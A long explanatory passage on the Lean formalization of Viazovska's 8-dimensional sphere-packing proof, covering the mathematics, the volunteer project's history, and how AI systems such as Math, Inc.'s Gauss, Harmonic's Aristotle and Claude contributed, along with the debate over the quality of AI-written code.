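# How mathematicians reacted when the AI system Gauss finished the sphere-packing formalization

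## Sphere packing, Lean and what it means to formalize a proof

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal balls can fill a space without overlapping. The mathematician Maryna Viazovska solved it for 8 dimensions in March 2016, and within a week she and four colleagues had solved it for 24. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the later effort to formalize the 8-dimensional proof, that is, to rewrite it in a programming language so strict that a computer can check every step. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began the project in March 2024, and other mathematicians joined them, most of them early in their careers. They were still working on it in early 2026 when Gauss, an AI agent built by the start-up Math, Inc., finished it. Formalization by an AI system is called autoformalization, and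 mathematicians have argued since then about what this instance was worth.

### The problem and where it stands

Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish* compares two ways to lay coins on a table, the two-dimensional version of the problem. Coins in straight rows and columns cover about 78.5% of the table. Shifting alternate rows sideways by half a coin, so that every coin touches six others, raises the share to about 90.7%, the maximum possible. In three dimensions, the way grocers usually stack oranges fills about 74% of the space.

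That share is the density of the packing. Because the space is infinite, the density has to be defined as a limit. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2016) gives the standard definition, which starts with the fraction of a ball of radius R, centered at a fixed point, that the packed balls cover. The density is the value this fraction approaches as R grows (strictly its limit superior, since the fraction for an irregular packing may never settle). The sphere-packing constant of a dimension is the supremum of the densities of all packings there, the least number that none of them exceeds.

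Exhibiting a packing shows that the constant is at least as large as its density. The hard part is ruling out every denser arrangement, including disorderly ones. Low dimensions are also a poor guide to high ones. In two and three dimensions, the best packing consists of the best layers from one dimension down, nestled together, but Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, notes that this method has stopped giving the best packing by dimension 10. In high dimensions, nobody can predict whether the densest packings are orderly.

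| Dimension | Densest packing | Density | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervals laid end to end | 1 | Trivial |
| 2 | Hexagonal | π/√12 ≈ 0.9069 | Axel Thue, early 20th century; László Fejes Tóth, 1940s |
| 3 | Face-centred cubic (the oranges) | π/√18 ≈ 0.7405 | Thomas Hales, 1998 |
| 8 | E8 lattice | π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537 | Viazovska, 2016 |
| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.0019 | Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska, 2016 |

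The list gives two names for dimension 2 because some experts thought Thue's argument incomplete. In July 2026, *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* (2026) still listed these five dimensions as the only solved cases. In September, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) put forward a proof in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* that the densest packing in dimension 4 has a density of π²/16, or about 61.7%. Lean, the proof assistant described below, has checked several finite steps of that proof but not all of it. If the proof is correct, dimension 4 is the sixth solved case.

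The number for dimension 8 takes only a few lines to work out. A lattice is a regular grid of points. The E8 lattice consists of all points whose eight coordinates have an even sum and are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers plus a half. The points (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½) both lie at distance √2 from the origin, and no lattice point other than the origin is closer. So balls of radius √2/2 centered on the lattice points touch without overlapping.

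Points with whole-number coordinates occur once per unit of volume, as do the points shifted by a half. The lattice contains the half of each set whose coordinates have an even sum, so it has one point, and hence one ball, per unit of volume. An 8-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and for r = √2/2 the factor r⁸ equals 1/16. Each ball therefore fills π⁴/384 of its unit of volume, or about 25.4%. This is high for the dimension. In Cohn's table of records, the best packing known in dimension 9 fills only about 14.6%.

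### The Cohn-Elkies bound and the magic function

To prove that nothing beats E8, one needs a ceiling on the density of every packing at once. Cohn and Elkies (2003), in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, found a way to get such ceilings from a single well-chosen function. Take a smooth function f on the space that dies away quickly at large distances, and let f̂ be its Fourier transform, which breaks f down into waves. Suppose that

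- f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive,
- f is zero or negative at every distance of r or more from the origin, and
- f̂ is never negative.

Then no packing in that dimension has a density above the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

Cohn's proof for lattice packings starts with a lattice scaled so that its nearest points are r apart, with V the volume of space per lattice point. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of f over the lattice with 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a companion lattice, called the dual. In the first sum, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f(0). In the second, no term is negative, so 1/V times the sum is at least f̂(0)/V. Hence f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, and since f(0) = f̂(0), V is at least 1. There is therefore at least one unit of volume per ball of radius r/2, which is the bound. A slightly longer version of the argument covers packings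 that repeat a cluster of balls periodically, and their densities can get arbitrarily close to the best possible for any packing.

In dimension 8, a function with r = √2 would give an upper bound on density equal to the volume of a ball of radius √2/2, which is π⁴/384. This is exactly the density of E8, so such a function would prove that no packing is denser. According to Viazovska, Cohn and Elkies obtained a bound only 1.000001 times the density of E8. They conjectured that functions giving the exact bound existed in dimensions 8 and 24. These became known as magic functions, but for thirteen years nobody could write one down.

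The proof of the bound shows what the function must look like. For the bound to equal the density of E8, every term the proof discards must be zero, so f and f̂ must both vanish at every point of E8 except the origin, that is, at the distances √2, √4, √6 and so on. It is easy to give one function these zeros but hard to give them to both, because any change to f also changes f̂. Viazovska built f from two pieces, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it flips. She obtained each piece as an integral of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions from number theory. The integrals run along paths in the complex plane, and some of these paths held up the human formalizers until Gauss dealt with them.

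Cohn reports that several people understood the proof within days. By 21 March, Cohn, Kumar and colleagues had adapted it to the Leech lattice in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2016). Viazovska received a Fields Medal in July 2022, and *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022) puts the 8-dimensional solution first among the reasons.

Hales's proof for three dimensions was much harder for mathematicians to accept. It was long and relied on heavy computer calculation, and Cohn calls it extraordinarily difficult to check. Hales eventually addressed this with a formal proof, published with 21 co-authors in 2015, that software can verify from start to finish.

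### Lean, mathlib and the working parts of a project

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for one another and leave routine steps to the reader, but a formal proof must include every step. Viazovska's paper, for instance, can define the pieces of the magic function by integrals between two points without naming the path, because any sensible path gives the same value. Hariharan and colleagues had to specify the paths, and they chose ones made of horizontal and vertical segments because a theorem about rectangles had already been formalized.

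They used Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. It combines a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs with a program that checks them. A small core called the kernel does the checking. Many larger tools search for proofs or fill in algebra, and bugs in these tools do no harm because the kernel still checks whatever they produce. The kernel checks proofs from AI systems in the same way, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them.

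The kernel does not check whether a definition means what people take it to mean. In the sphere-packing code, a packing consists of a set of centres and a positive number, the separation, such that any two centres are at least that far apart. Each centre then gets a ball whose radius is half the separation. If someone had forgotten to halve it, the balls could overlap, and Lean would still certify theorems about the wrong objects. So a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not the proof.

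Most people who formalize a proof in Lean build on mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics. Human reviewers examine everything that goes into it. When the sphere-packing project began, mathlib already contained many of the facts about modular forms that the project would need. The project also had to construct a related function, E₂, and that construction is now part of mathlib.

Large projects also need a plan, called a blueprint. It explains the proof in detail in ordinary mathematical language, divides it into pieces small enough for one person to formalize, and includes a graph showing which pieces depend on which. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a blueprint for the prime number theorem, a result about how primes thin out among larger numbers. Volunteers, including software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend, each took a piece and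 proved it without needing to understand the rest or know each other.

What lets people work in any order is a keyword, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. This is the project's main theorem as Hariharan and colleagues state it, with the proof taken out:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second states that the sphere-packing constant in dimension 8 equals the density of the E8 packing. The value of that density, π⁴/384, does not appear and has to be calculated separately. The proof should come after `by`, where the file has `sorry` instead. Lean gives a warning about the `sorry` but accepts the file, and other people can already use the theorem in their own work as if somebody had proved it.

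To fill the gap, someone must replace the last line with steps that the kernel accepts. Half of the equation, that the constant is at least the density of E8, is quick to prove because E8 is one of the packings that the constant ranges over. The other half, that the constant is no larger, requires the Cohn-Elkies bound and a magic function with all the required properties. In a project like this, each of those begins as a theorem with its own `sorry` and depends on smaller theorems, such as that the function decays fast enough, that the Fourier transform acts on its two pieces as it should, and that certain combinations of modular forms stay positive. Lean tracks these dependencies, so one `sorry` far down leaves the main theorem unproved. A development with none left is called "sorry-free".

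Contributors submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared repository. *Sphere Packing in Lean*, the project's entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, requires each pull request to pass automatic checks, get a reviewer's approval and not conflict with the existing code. The maintainers, Christopher Birkbeck, Hariharan, Bhavik Mehta and Seewoo Lee, decide what enters the repository.

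After the kernel has passed a proof, reviewers still check whether a lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to a theorem) is general enough for others to use, whether mathlib already has it, and whether a person could repair the proof if a change elsewhere broke it. Very long proofs are hard to maintain and slow to compile, as Hariharan and colleagues point out, and proving a known fact again only adds bulk. Correct code can also fail to meet the project's own standards, which the maintainers describe in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* as fairly strict, if not "mathlib-strict".

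### A certificate or a library

People formalize proofs for two different reasons, and the dispute over Gauss turns on the difference between them.

One reason to formalize a proof is to obtain a certificate that the theorem is true. Hales needed one because human readers had struggled to check his argument. The need has grown now that AI systems produce new mathematics faster than people can read it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, announced ten results that one of its models had found, including new upper bounds for sphere packing in high dimensions, and the company issued each with what it called a Lean certificate. A reader who wants to know whether such a theorem is true needs only the definitions, the statement and confirmation that Lean's kernel accepted the proof, however ugly that proof is.

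The other reason is to build a library of code that people can read and learn from, with definitions and lemmas they can use in later work. The prime number theorem is more than a century old, and no one was waiting for confirmation of it. According to the Simons Foundation's account, the value of formalizing it lies in the lemmas, which future researchers can reuse. For this purpose, most of what matters is the proof itself. Lean's certificate also doesn't show that a result is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who helped lead the prime number project, remarks in the same account that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

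The same formalization can both confirm a proof and clarify it. The mathematician Peter Scholze wanted both in 2021, when he asked Lean users to formalize a complicated new proof of his. But Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is correct. Turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library mathematics takes further work, which Kontorovich calls canonization.

Viazovska's theorem hardly needed formal verification to confirm it. Experts understood the proof within days of its appearance, and by 2024 it had stood for eight years. Jeremy Avigad, a specialist in formal proof at Carnegie Mellon University and Hariharan's doctoral adviser, has written that its correctness "was never in doubt", and Hariharan and colleagues quote him with approval. They said they aimed to produce a Lean proof that would be "readable, maintainable, and reusable".

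## The human project and what its members wanted from it, 2024 to autumn 2025

The sphere-packing project began as a way for a student to learn a proof from the mathematician who found it. On 29 November 2023 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave a lecture at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Hariharan, then a third-year Imperial undergraduate on exchange at EPFL, went to say hello to Buzzard, who had introduced him to Lean. Viazovska, a professor at EPFL, went to hear what Buzzard had to say about teaching mathematics to a computer. Buzzard introduced the two at the reception. According to the project maintainers' history on the Lean community blog, the idea took shape there that Hariharan could learn the mathematics of 8-dimensional sphere packing from Viazovska by formalizing it.

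Hariharan had already formalized smaller results. According to the *Projects* section of his website, he worked with Buzzard in the summer of 2022 on a theorem about splitting fractions of polynomials into simpler ones, and his proof became part of mathlib.

### From a private repository to a thesis

Hariharan and Viazovska first met to discuss the project in late February 2024. Within three months they had a repository, some basic Lean code and a first blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean*. Viazovska wrote the blueprint's text herself at Buzzard's suggestion, and it read like a more detailed version of her paper. They kept the repository private until it had enough groundwork for outsiders to build on, but Viazovska announced the project at a workshop in Edinburgh on 31 May.

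Three people joined soon afterwards. Christopher Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, had been adding modular forms to mathlib. Gareth Ma, a third-year undergraduate at the University of Warwick, was looking for a formalization project in number theory and analysis, and wrote much of the basic code about packings. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had a new proof of the last step of Viazovska's argument.

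That step concerns the two pieces of the magic function. Viazovska calls the one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged a, and the one whose sign it flips b. Since the function and its transform differ only in the sign of b, the Cohn-Elkies conditions on them come down to two inequalities that also differ only in a sign:

0 < φ₀ + (36/π²)ψ and 0 < φ₀ − (36/π²)ψ

Here φ₀ and ψ are the combinations of modular forms inside the integrals for a and b, and 36/π² comes from the ratio in which the magic function mixes a and b. Both inequalities must hold everywhere on the positive imaginary axis.

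Viazovska proved the modular form inequalities by approximating coefficients and analyzing the result numerically. Lee (2024), in *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*, proved them without approximations. The group adopted Lee's proof because it looked easier to formalize. Hariharan and colleagues note that it also gave the group a reason to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. These functions obey the symmetries of modular forms up to a correction, and they appear in other parts of number theory.

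Over the summer of 2024, Hariharan, Birkbeck, Lee and Ma formalized large parts of the first two sections of Viazovska's paper, which cover packings and the Cohn-Elkies bound. In late August, shortly before leaving Lausanne, Hariharan ran into Bhavik Mehta at EPFL, and Mehta later supervised his master's thesis at Imperial. Ma moved to Oxford for a master's degree and became less active. Birkbeck and Lee kept working on modular forms.

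Some of that work meant supplying standard textbook facts. One was a formula for the dimension of the finite-dimensional space of modular forms of a given weight (a number that governs how the forms transform). When the dimension is one, any two forms in the space are multiples of each other, so comparing a single coefficient shows whether they are equal. The project needed the formula to prove identities this way. But mathlib had too little contour integration (integration along paths in the complex plane) for the usual proof, so the group had to find another. Birkbeck proved key ingredients with David Loeffler, a frequent collaborator on modular forms in mathlib.

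### Rectangles and quarter circles

Hariharan's thesis, *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8* (2025), covers the fourth of the paper's five sections, the construction of a and b. Contour integration caused much of the difficulty. Cauchy's theorem lets a mathematician move a path of integration as long as the function is well behaved in the region between the old and new paths. A general version in Lean would need a precise account of the region that a closed curve encloses. The Jordan curve theorem provides one, but nobody had formalized it in Lean. When Hariharan met Thomas Hales in Pittsburgh in March 2025, Hales's first question was how the project would manage without it.

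Mathlib did have Cauchy's theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, where the inside is easy to describe. Hariharan extended it to a rectangle with no top, which he needed to show that a and b vanish at the right distances. This shape is a horizontal segment with a vertical line rising from each end. Cutting both lines off at height m gives an ordinary rectangle, so mathlib's theorem applies. As m grows, the integral along the top edge shrinks to zero, because the function does. In the limit, the integral up one line equals the integral along the segment and then up the other line.

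This worked so neatly that Hariharan defined a and b with rectangular paths throughout, but he then had to bound six integrals for each piece, where Viazovska's paper has four. He wrote a separate file for each integral on nearly the same pattern, so that he could adapt one file for another integral by changing little more than the formula at the top.

The other drawback was harder to deal with. To show that the Fourier transform leaves the function a unchanged, the proof replaces z with −1/z, which turns the path's straight edges into circular arcs. Straightening them again requires Cauchy's theorem for a region bounded by two straight lines and a quarter circle. Circular paths would have made this step easier, but the open-topped rectangle argument would no longer have applied directly. The region also touches the real line, where the modular forms are not defined. Hariharan suggested several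 approaches in the thesis and expected all of them to be difficult. No human member of the project had formalized this step by the time Gauss did.

The thesis work also produced a general tool for arithmetic with complex numbers. People write Lean proofs largely with commands called tactics, and the standard one for arithmetic, `norm_num`, could not handle expressions containing i, the square root of −1, so it could not prove that (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2. Heather Macbeth, who was running a seminar at Imperial on writing tactics, drafted the basic structure of a new one, and Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie completed it. Their tactic splits an expression into its real and imaginary parts and runs `norm_num` on each.

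Hariharan submitted the thesis on 9 June 2025, and it won a prize at Imperial for the best individual final-year project. In its conclusion, he wrote that the formalization was still fairly far from complete.

### Opening the work to volunteers

The repository had stayed private during that academic year so that outside contributions would not affect Hariharan's degree. On 13 June 2025 Viazovska made it public in her talk *Formalizing the sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2025) at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Hariharan invited contributions the same day in *Announcements* (2025), a thread on the Lean users' chat server.

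The maintainers posted tasks as numbered issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and volunteers claimed them. Pietro Monticone, a Lean contributor, helped set up a dashboard to track them. Monticone (2024) had already described such a system for another Lean project, where a volunteer who commented "claim" on an issue got the task automatically if nobody else had it. The sphere-packing project's first outside pull request came from Aaron Hill, Alex Nguyen and Julian Berman.

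Newcomers did not need to know Lean well. In August 2025 a computer science undergraduate who was new to Lean asked on the chat server where to start. Birkbeck pointed him to the open issues and told him to claim whatever looked doable. The student picked one about modular forms. Lee replied that another task should come first because it would supply some of the tools, and offered to do that one himself, though slowly. In November Lee reported that the groundwork was ready for review and that it included the student's lemma, stated in Lean with a `sorry` in place of the proof. Nobody seems to have minded that this took nearly three months.

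This exchange took place in *Complex analysis* (2025), a thread that began when Patrick Massot, the mathematician who wrote the blueprint software, asked which theorems the project needed. In July, participants in the thread had found a mistake in Viazovska's published paper. Buzzard was worried that one of the integrals in the definition of *a* might not exist. It runs from 1 to i, and its integrand contains φ₀(−1/(z − 1))·(z − 1)². At a small height ε directly above 1, this equals −ε²·φ₀(i/ε), so whether the integral exists depends on how φ₀ behaves far up the imaginary axis.

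The paper and the blueprint that followed it bounded the size of φ₀(z) by a multiple of e^(−2πiz), which grows exponentially with the imaginary part of z. Buzzard assumed that φ₀ grew too, which would make the integral infinite. Mehta and Lee went through the calculation with him, and they agreed that φ₀ shrinks exponentially and that the exponent in the paper had the wrong sign. The printed bound was technically true but far too weak to be useful. The error did not affect the theorem, but tracking it down made the group work out exactly why the integral converges.

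From 20 October 2025 the project also held a weekly meeting, the "packathon", on Zoom and at Carnegie Mellon, where Hariharan had started a PhD that autumn. In *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (2025) he announced the meetings as informal brainstorming sessions and credited the name to David Renshaw, another participant. After the first one he moved them from early evening to the morning so that people in Britain and the rest of Europe could join.

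Early work included the Poisson summation formula, on which the Cohn-Elkies bound depends. Mathlib had the formula only for sums over the integers, and the project needed it for lattices in higher dimensions. Yongxi (Aaron) Lin, another PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, led this effort and gave parts to others. One volunteer asked to take on a step about the convergence of a series. Another was still working through a Lean textbook and planned to look at a lemma Lin had suggested.

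Moritz Doll, who had written mathlib code that the project relied on, proposed what he called a slick proof of the formula, for which mathlib already had almost everything. Hariharan replied that the group was following a textbook proof that seemed more elementary, though he was not sure it was. The textbook proof required extra lemmas, but these looked like useful generalizations of mathlib results, so Hariharan saw them as "an opportunity for a bit of library building". Someone who only wanted the theorem verified would have had reason to choose Doll's proof and avoid the extra lemmas.

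### What the group wanted

The best-known accounts of the project's aims were written after Gauss had finished, when the project's members had reason to stress whatever Gauss had not supplied. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, writes that the participants wanted to revisit Viazovska's results, understand them better, and build libraries and infrastructure for later work. Hariharan and colleagues add that the project aimed to produce a proof that others could read and maintain.

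The group's actions before Gauss finished largely support this. Hariharan started the project to learn the proof. The group chose Lee's inequalities partly because of the theory it would have to build. In October, months before the news about Gauss, Hariharan already considered extra lemmas a benefit.

Hariharan also wanted the achievement of formalizing a prestigious result, which Avigad does not mention. In the thesis, he presented the project as a challenge to the people who formalize mathematics, and wrote that formalizing a result of such prestige "would be a landmark achievement". He hoped to finish much faster than Hales, whose formal proof had taken over a decade. In the abstract of a talk at Cambridge in October 2025, Hariharan (2025) wrote that nobody had yet formalized work both as recent and as highly acclaimed as Viazovska's, and that he had set out to test Lean's capabilities.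 Anyone who completed the proof first could take that achievement from the group, even if nobody would want to reuse their code.

It mattered more to people at the start of their careers, as many of the members were. Birkbeck, Hariharan, Lee, Ma, Mehta and Viazovska wrote the blueprint. Hariharan and Ma were undergraduates when they joined, and Lee was a doctoral student. Hariharan and Lee, two of the four maintainers, were still students in early 2026. In late October 2025, when all four maintainers had to leave a packathon after half an hour, Lin took over the meeting.

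By then the project had its definitions, a precise statement of the main theorem, constructions of the functions a and b, and a growing theory of modular forms. It still lacked Poisson summation in eight dimensions, a proof that periodic packings can come arbitrarily close to the best possible density, the effect of the Fourier transform on a and b, and the final inequalities. Volunteers were working on several of these when AI companies began offering their systems to the project.

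## AI companies join in, September 2025 to January 2026

Before Math, Inc. finished the sphere-packing proof, it used Gauss to reach a goal of another volunteer project. Kontorovich and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been running that project since early 2024. In September 2025 the company announced in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, producing about 25,000 lines of Lean with more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. Many of the arguments mathematicians later had about sphere packing first came up in the discussion of this result.

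### The strong prime number theorem

The strong version of the prime number theorem says that the error in the theorem's estimate of the number of primes up to x is at most a constant times x·e^(−c√(log x)), for some positive number c. By the end of July 2025 the volunteers had proved a version with a weaker bound, which has a smaller power of log x in place of the square root. To go further they needed more results from complex analysis, including the Borel-Carathéodory theorem, which bounds the size of a function on a disc using an upper bound for its real part on a larger disc.

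Gauss built on the volunteers' work and had human help. Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student at EPFL who had helped start Math, Inc., answered questions about this in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), a thread he opened on the Lean users' chat server. Gauss had generated four of the files. Math, Inc. had adapted three others from the volunteers' project, changing a few statements and using Gauss to repair the proofs. People wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of the informal proofs in it.

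When Gauss could not prove a statement, it analyzed why. The Lean version of the statement might be wrong, the step might be too big, or the blueprint might contain a mistake. A mathematician then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate statements. Kontorovich (2025) writes in *The Shape of Math To Come* that Jared Lichtman, one of the company's leaders, broke the proof into steps, which Gauss translated and proved on its own. Adam Topaz, a Lean user who found the result really impressive, observed that an ordinary proof would not state most of the blueprint's lemmas.

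Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, asked what happened when Gauss wrote a true statement that was not the intended one. His example was `1/2 < 1`. By default, Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the theorem means only that 0 is less than 1. Lean's kernel accepts it, but it is useless in a later step about the fraction one half. Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas in later steps and sometimes used them, and people had to step in when a faulty statement could not be proved.

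Rute also opened a thread about how to check so much code, *Checking large AI generated projects* (2025). Code that passes the kernel can still mislead a reader, for instance by changing what notation means so that the final theorem looks right but isn't. Rute proposed copying the main theorem and the definitions it depends on into a short separate file, with `sorry` in place of any proofs, and having a person inspect that file. One program would then recheck every proof in the full project, and another would confirm that the project's final theorem was the one the person had inspected. The strong prime number theorem was an easy case because its statement uses only one definition from outside mathlib. Rute expected human review to become a bottleneck as such projects multiplied.

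### Praise for the result, complaints about the code

Most commenters in Poiroux's thread were impressed. Kontorovich called it a great achievement that showed how close mathematicians might be to formalizing much more, much faster, though he added that there were many caveats.

The complaints were mostly about the code. Filippo Nuccio searched it for the words `structure` and `class`, which Lean users write when they define new kinds of objects, and found neither. He thought a human team would have defined some new kinds of objects in a project of that size, based on ideas it developed along the way. David Renshaw, who joined the sphere-packing project soon afterwards, ran a tool that looks for shorter proofs. It found one lemma that duplicated another and two that followed trivially from existing results. Kim Morrison wanted to know whether Gauss could repair its proofs when Lean and mathlib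 changed, as they constantly do. Wrenna Robson called the code "ugly work" and its design nearly useless in itself, but thought better training could fix that. Another participant, a software engineer, said that AI systems write flat, repetitive code in his field too, unless someone tells them not to.

Rute noted that the original project had been a chance for people to learn Lean, and that in some ways Gauss had "scooped" them. They could move on to another project, but an AI system might scoop that one too. He asked Buzzard, who was leading an effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, how he would feel if Math, Inc. got there first. "I would be elated!" Buzzard replied. But he was much less sure that such systems could write definitions in the style mathlib requires.

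Buzzard answered as someone who wants the theorem in Lean as soon as possible. Kontorovich had a similar motive. He writes in his essay that he took up formalization because proofs in his field run to scores of pages and one wrong minus sign can ruin them. But mathematicians produce new mathematics faster than anyone adds it to formal libraries, so he concluded that formalization would never catch up without AI.

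### How the volunteers carried on

The day after Poiroux opened his thread, Kontorovich asked for a volunteer to copy the missing parts of the proof into the original project (*Merging with Morph*, 2025; Morph was Math, Inc.'s earlier name). He guessed that about 1,000 of Gauss's 22,000 lines would be enough. One of the missing parts was the Borel-Carathéodory theorem, which the volunteer Shuhao Song had claimed, and Kontorovich apologized to Song for the scoop. Jesse Han, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, gave the project permission to use anything it found useful.

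Nobody simply copied the code. Alastair Irving, another contributor, estimated that the project would need about half of it, and said that tidying so many small lemmas would be a fairly thankless task. Tao suggested starting with a new blueprint designed for people. He also said that the project's only stated goal had been to formalize versions of the theorem, but that its members probably also had goals for how the formalization should be structured and how people should achieve it. Gauss had given them a reason to spell these out. In a May 2026 talk, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) ranked formalizations by how well organized they are. He put the "bare proof" at the bottom, because it shows that a theorem is true but is hard to move into a better-organized library.

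Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist, questioned whether tidying proofs was worth the effort. He agreed that a project needs well-chosen statements, but argued that once Lean has accepted a proof, later theorems use only what it proves, not how. Buzzard answered that new versions of Lean regularly break old code and somebody has to fix it, so messy proofs take up other people's time for years. Irving reported that Math, Inc. had switched off most of mathlib's linters, programs that flag poor style. As a result, some theorems included unnecessary assumptions. Tao was happy to leave routine calculations to AI, but thought anyone generalizing the theorem would do better to start from a proof that people had written or reorganized.

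In October Buzzard said that Math, Inc. was talking to several groups, including some whose work he wanted to see in mathlib. He was "genuinely scared" that AI companies would prove useful theorems in poor code, publish a blog post and move on without tidying up. His worry was about the code others would have to maintain rather than about being beaten, since he had been elated at the idea of losing the race to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

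Radziwill ended up rewriting the Borel-Carathéodory theorem himself, and promised to pay attention to code quality this time. He then worked on a related bound for the derivative of a function on a disc of radius r, given a bound M for its real part on a disc of radius R. The blueprint had 16MR²/(R − r)³, and Radziwill proved 2M(R + r)/(R − r)². When r is half of R, these come to 128M/R and 12M/R, so in this case repeating work that an AI system had already done produced a bound more than ten times tighter.

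Progress was slow, though. In January 2026 Steven Rossi, a software engineer, asked in *Math-Inc Pulls* (2026) whether the project still wanted its own version of the derivative bound. Radziwill replied that he had one but had never got around to submitting it. His simplified proof of the Borel-Carathéodory theorem had been waiting at mathlib for almost three months. Another contributor explained that it was not in the review queue because Radziwill had not updated it for a change in how Lean code is organized.

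Irving noticed that one of the blueprint's informal proofs did not work. It took the logarithm of a complex function f, but a complex number has many logarithms, and the proof gave no way to choose among them consistently. He proposed constructing a function g whose derivative is f′/f and then showing that e^g equals f. Mathlib already had the result needed to construct g.

The project as a whole became busier after Gauss's announcement. By late February 2026, more than half the threads in *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, the project's channel on Lean Zulip, had received a message that year. Much of the activity came from a new effort that Tao hosted there, described in IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*. It concerns estimates with actual numbers in place of unspecified constants, where a single arithmetic error can make every later bound untrustworthy. Tao planned to use AI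 as heavily as possible for this tedious work, and volunteers discussed how to use AI tools and when to disclose their use. The channel's thread on the strong prime number theorem had only two messages; the volunteers were still there, but most were working on something else.

### The sphere-packing team takes up AI

The sphere-packing team began working with AI companies a few weeks after these discussions. According to the maintainers' history on the Lean community blog, Vikram Shanker of Harmonic contacted the team in late October 2025. The company invited them to use Aristotle, its AI system for proving theorems in Lean, and many people in the project became early users. Several pull requests with Aristotle's proofs followed over the next few weeks, most from Monticone, who had helped set up the project's dashboard.

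Lichtman contacted the team soon after Harmonic did. When the team met him and his colleagues, it learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. The maintainers write that they were amazed. They began to receive pull requests from Math, Inc. as well.

These proofs still left large gaps. Hariharan and colleagues report that the project had no formal proof of how the Fourier transform acts on *a* and *b*, the step with the quarter circle, until Gauss completed the theorem. So whatever Gauss proved about contours in the autumn had not given the project that step.

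In December the team went to ItaLean, a meeting in Bologna organized by Monticone and Lorenzo Luccioli. Yoichi Hirai, who attended, wrote afterwards that people mentioned Aristotle and Gauss more than any other tools. Hariharan and Viazovska gave a joint talk highlighting what AI had contributed to their project and discussing how it could contribute better. They also openly invited AI companies to join in.

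At the same meeting, they and Mehta taught a working group to do some of the formalization by hand. Hariharan set it the task of proving a formula for *a* at distances beyond √2 from the origin:

a(x) = −4 sin²(π‖x‖²/2) · (an integral)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance. At √4, √6 and so on, the sine is zero, so *a* is zero too, as the magic function requires. Because the sine is squared, these are double zeros, where the function touches zero without changing sign.

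Tito Sacchi, a student at the University of Pavia, led the work and found parts of it "quite painful". Hariharan's definitions described each edge of the rectangular path with its own parameter, while the theorem about rectangles used ordinary integrals over intervals. To connect them, Sacchi needed a lemma that nobody would mention in an ordinary proof: an integral does not change if one shifts the interval and the function together.

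Soon after the meeting, Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, contacted Hariharan. Freer had written a set of Lean "skills" for Anthropic's Claude, and within a few weeks he submitted 36 pull requests. The maintainers had merged 16 of them by the time they wrote their history. The other 20 may have been fine, since with AI help Freer could evidently produce proofs faster than four maintainers could accept them.

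In January 2026 two of the maintainers tried "vibe proving", in which a person tells an AI system what to prove and leaves most of the Lean code to it. Birkbeck used Freer's skills with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove a version of the residue theorem. The theorem gives the integral of a function around a closed path from the function's behavior at the points inside where it blows up. The team had been working around Mathlib's lack of contour integration since 2024.

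Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to fill one of the project's main gaps from the autumn, the proof that in every dimension periodic packings can get as close as one likes to the best possible density. Hariharan presented this work at a workshop on mathematics and AI in Aarhus later that month.

The team's members had invited AI companies to take part, accepted proofs written with Aristotle and Claude, and used chatbots on their own main theorem. In all these cases, they could see what the AI was working on and decide what to merge. Their later complaints about Math, Inc. were therefore not a rejection of AI as such.

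### A challenge that only one company could enter

The team also wanted to find out how good these systems were. In mid-November, Hariharan and his colleagues had worked with Luccioli and Monticone to design an autoformalization challenge for ItaLean. According to the history on the Lean community blog, the three tasks came from the theory of modular forms, the magic function's construction and the final inequalities. For each task, they would write out the statement and proof in ordinary mathematical language, and AI agents would translate them into Lean.

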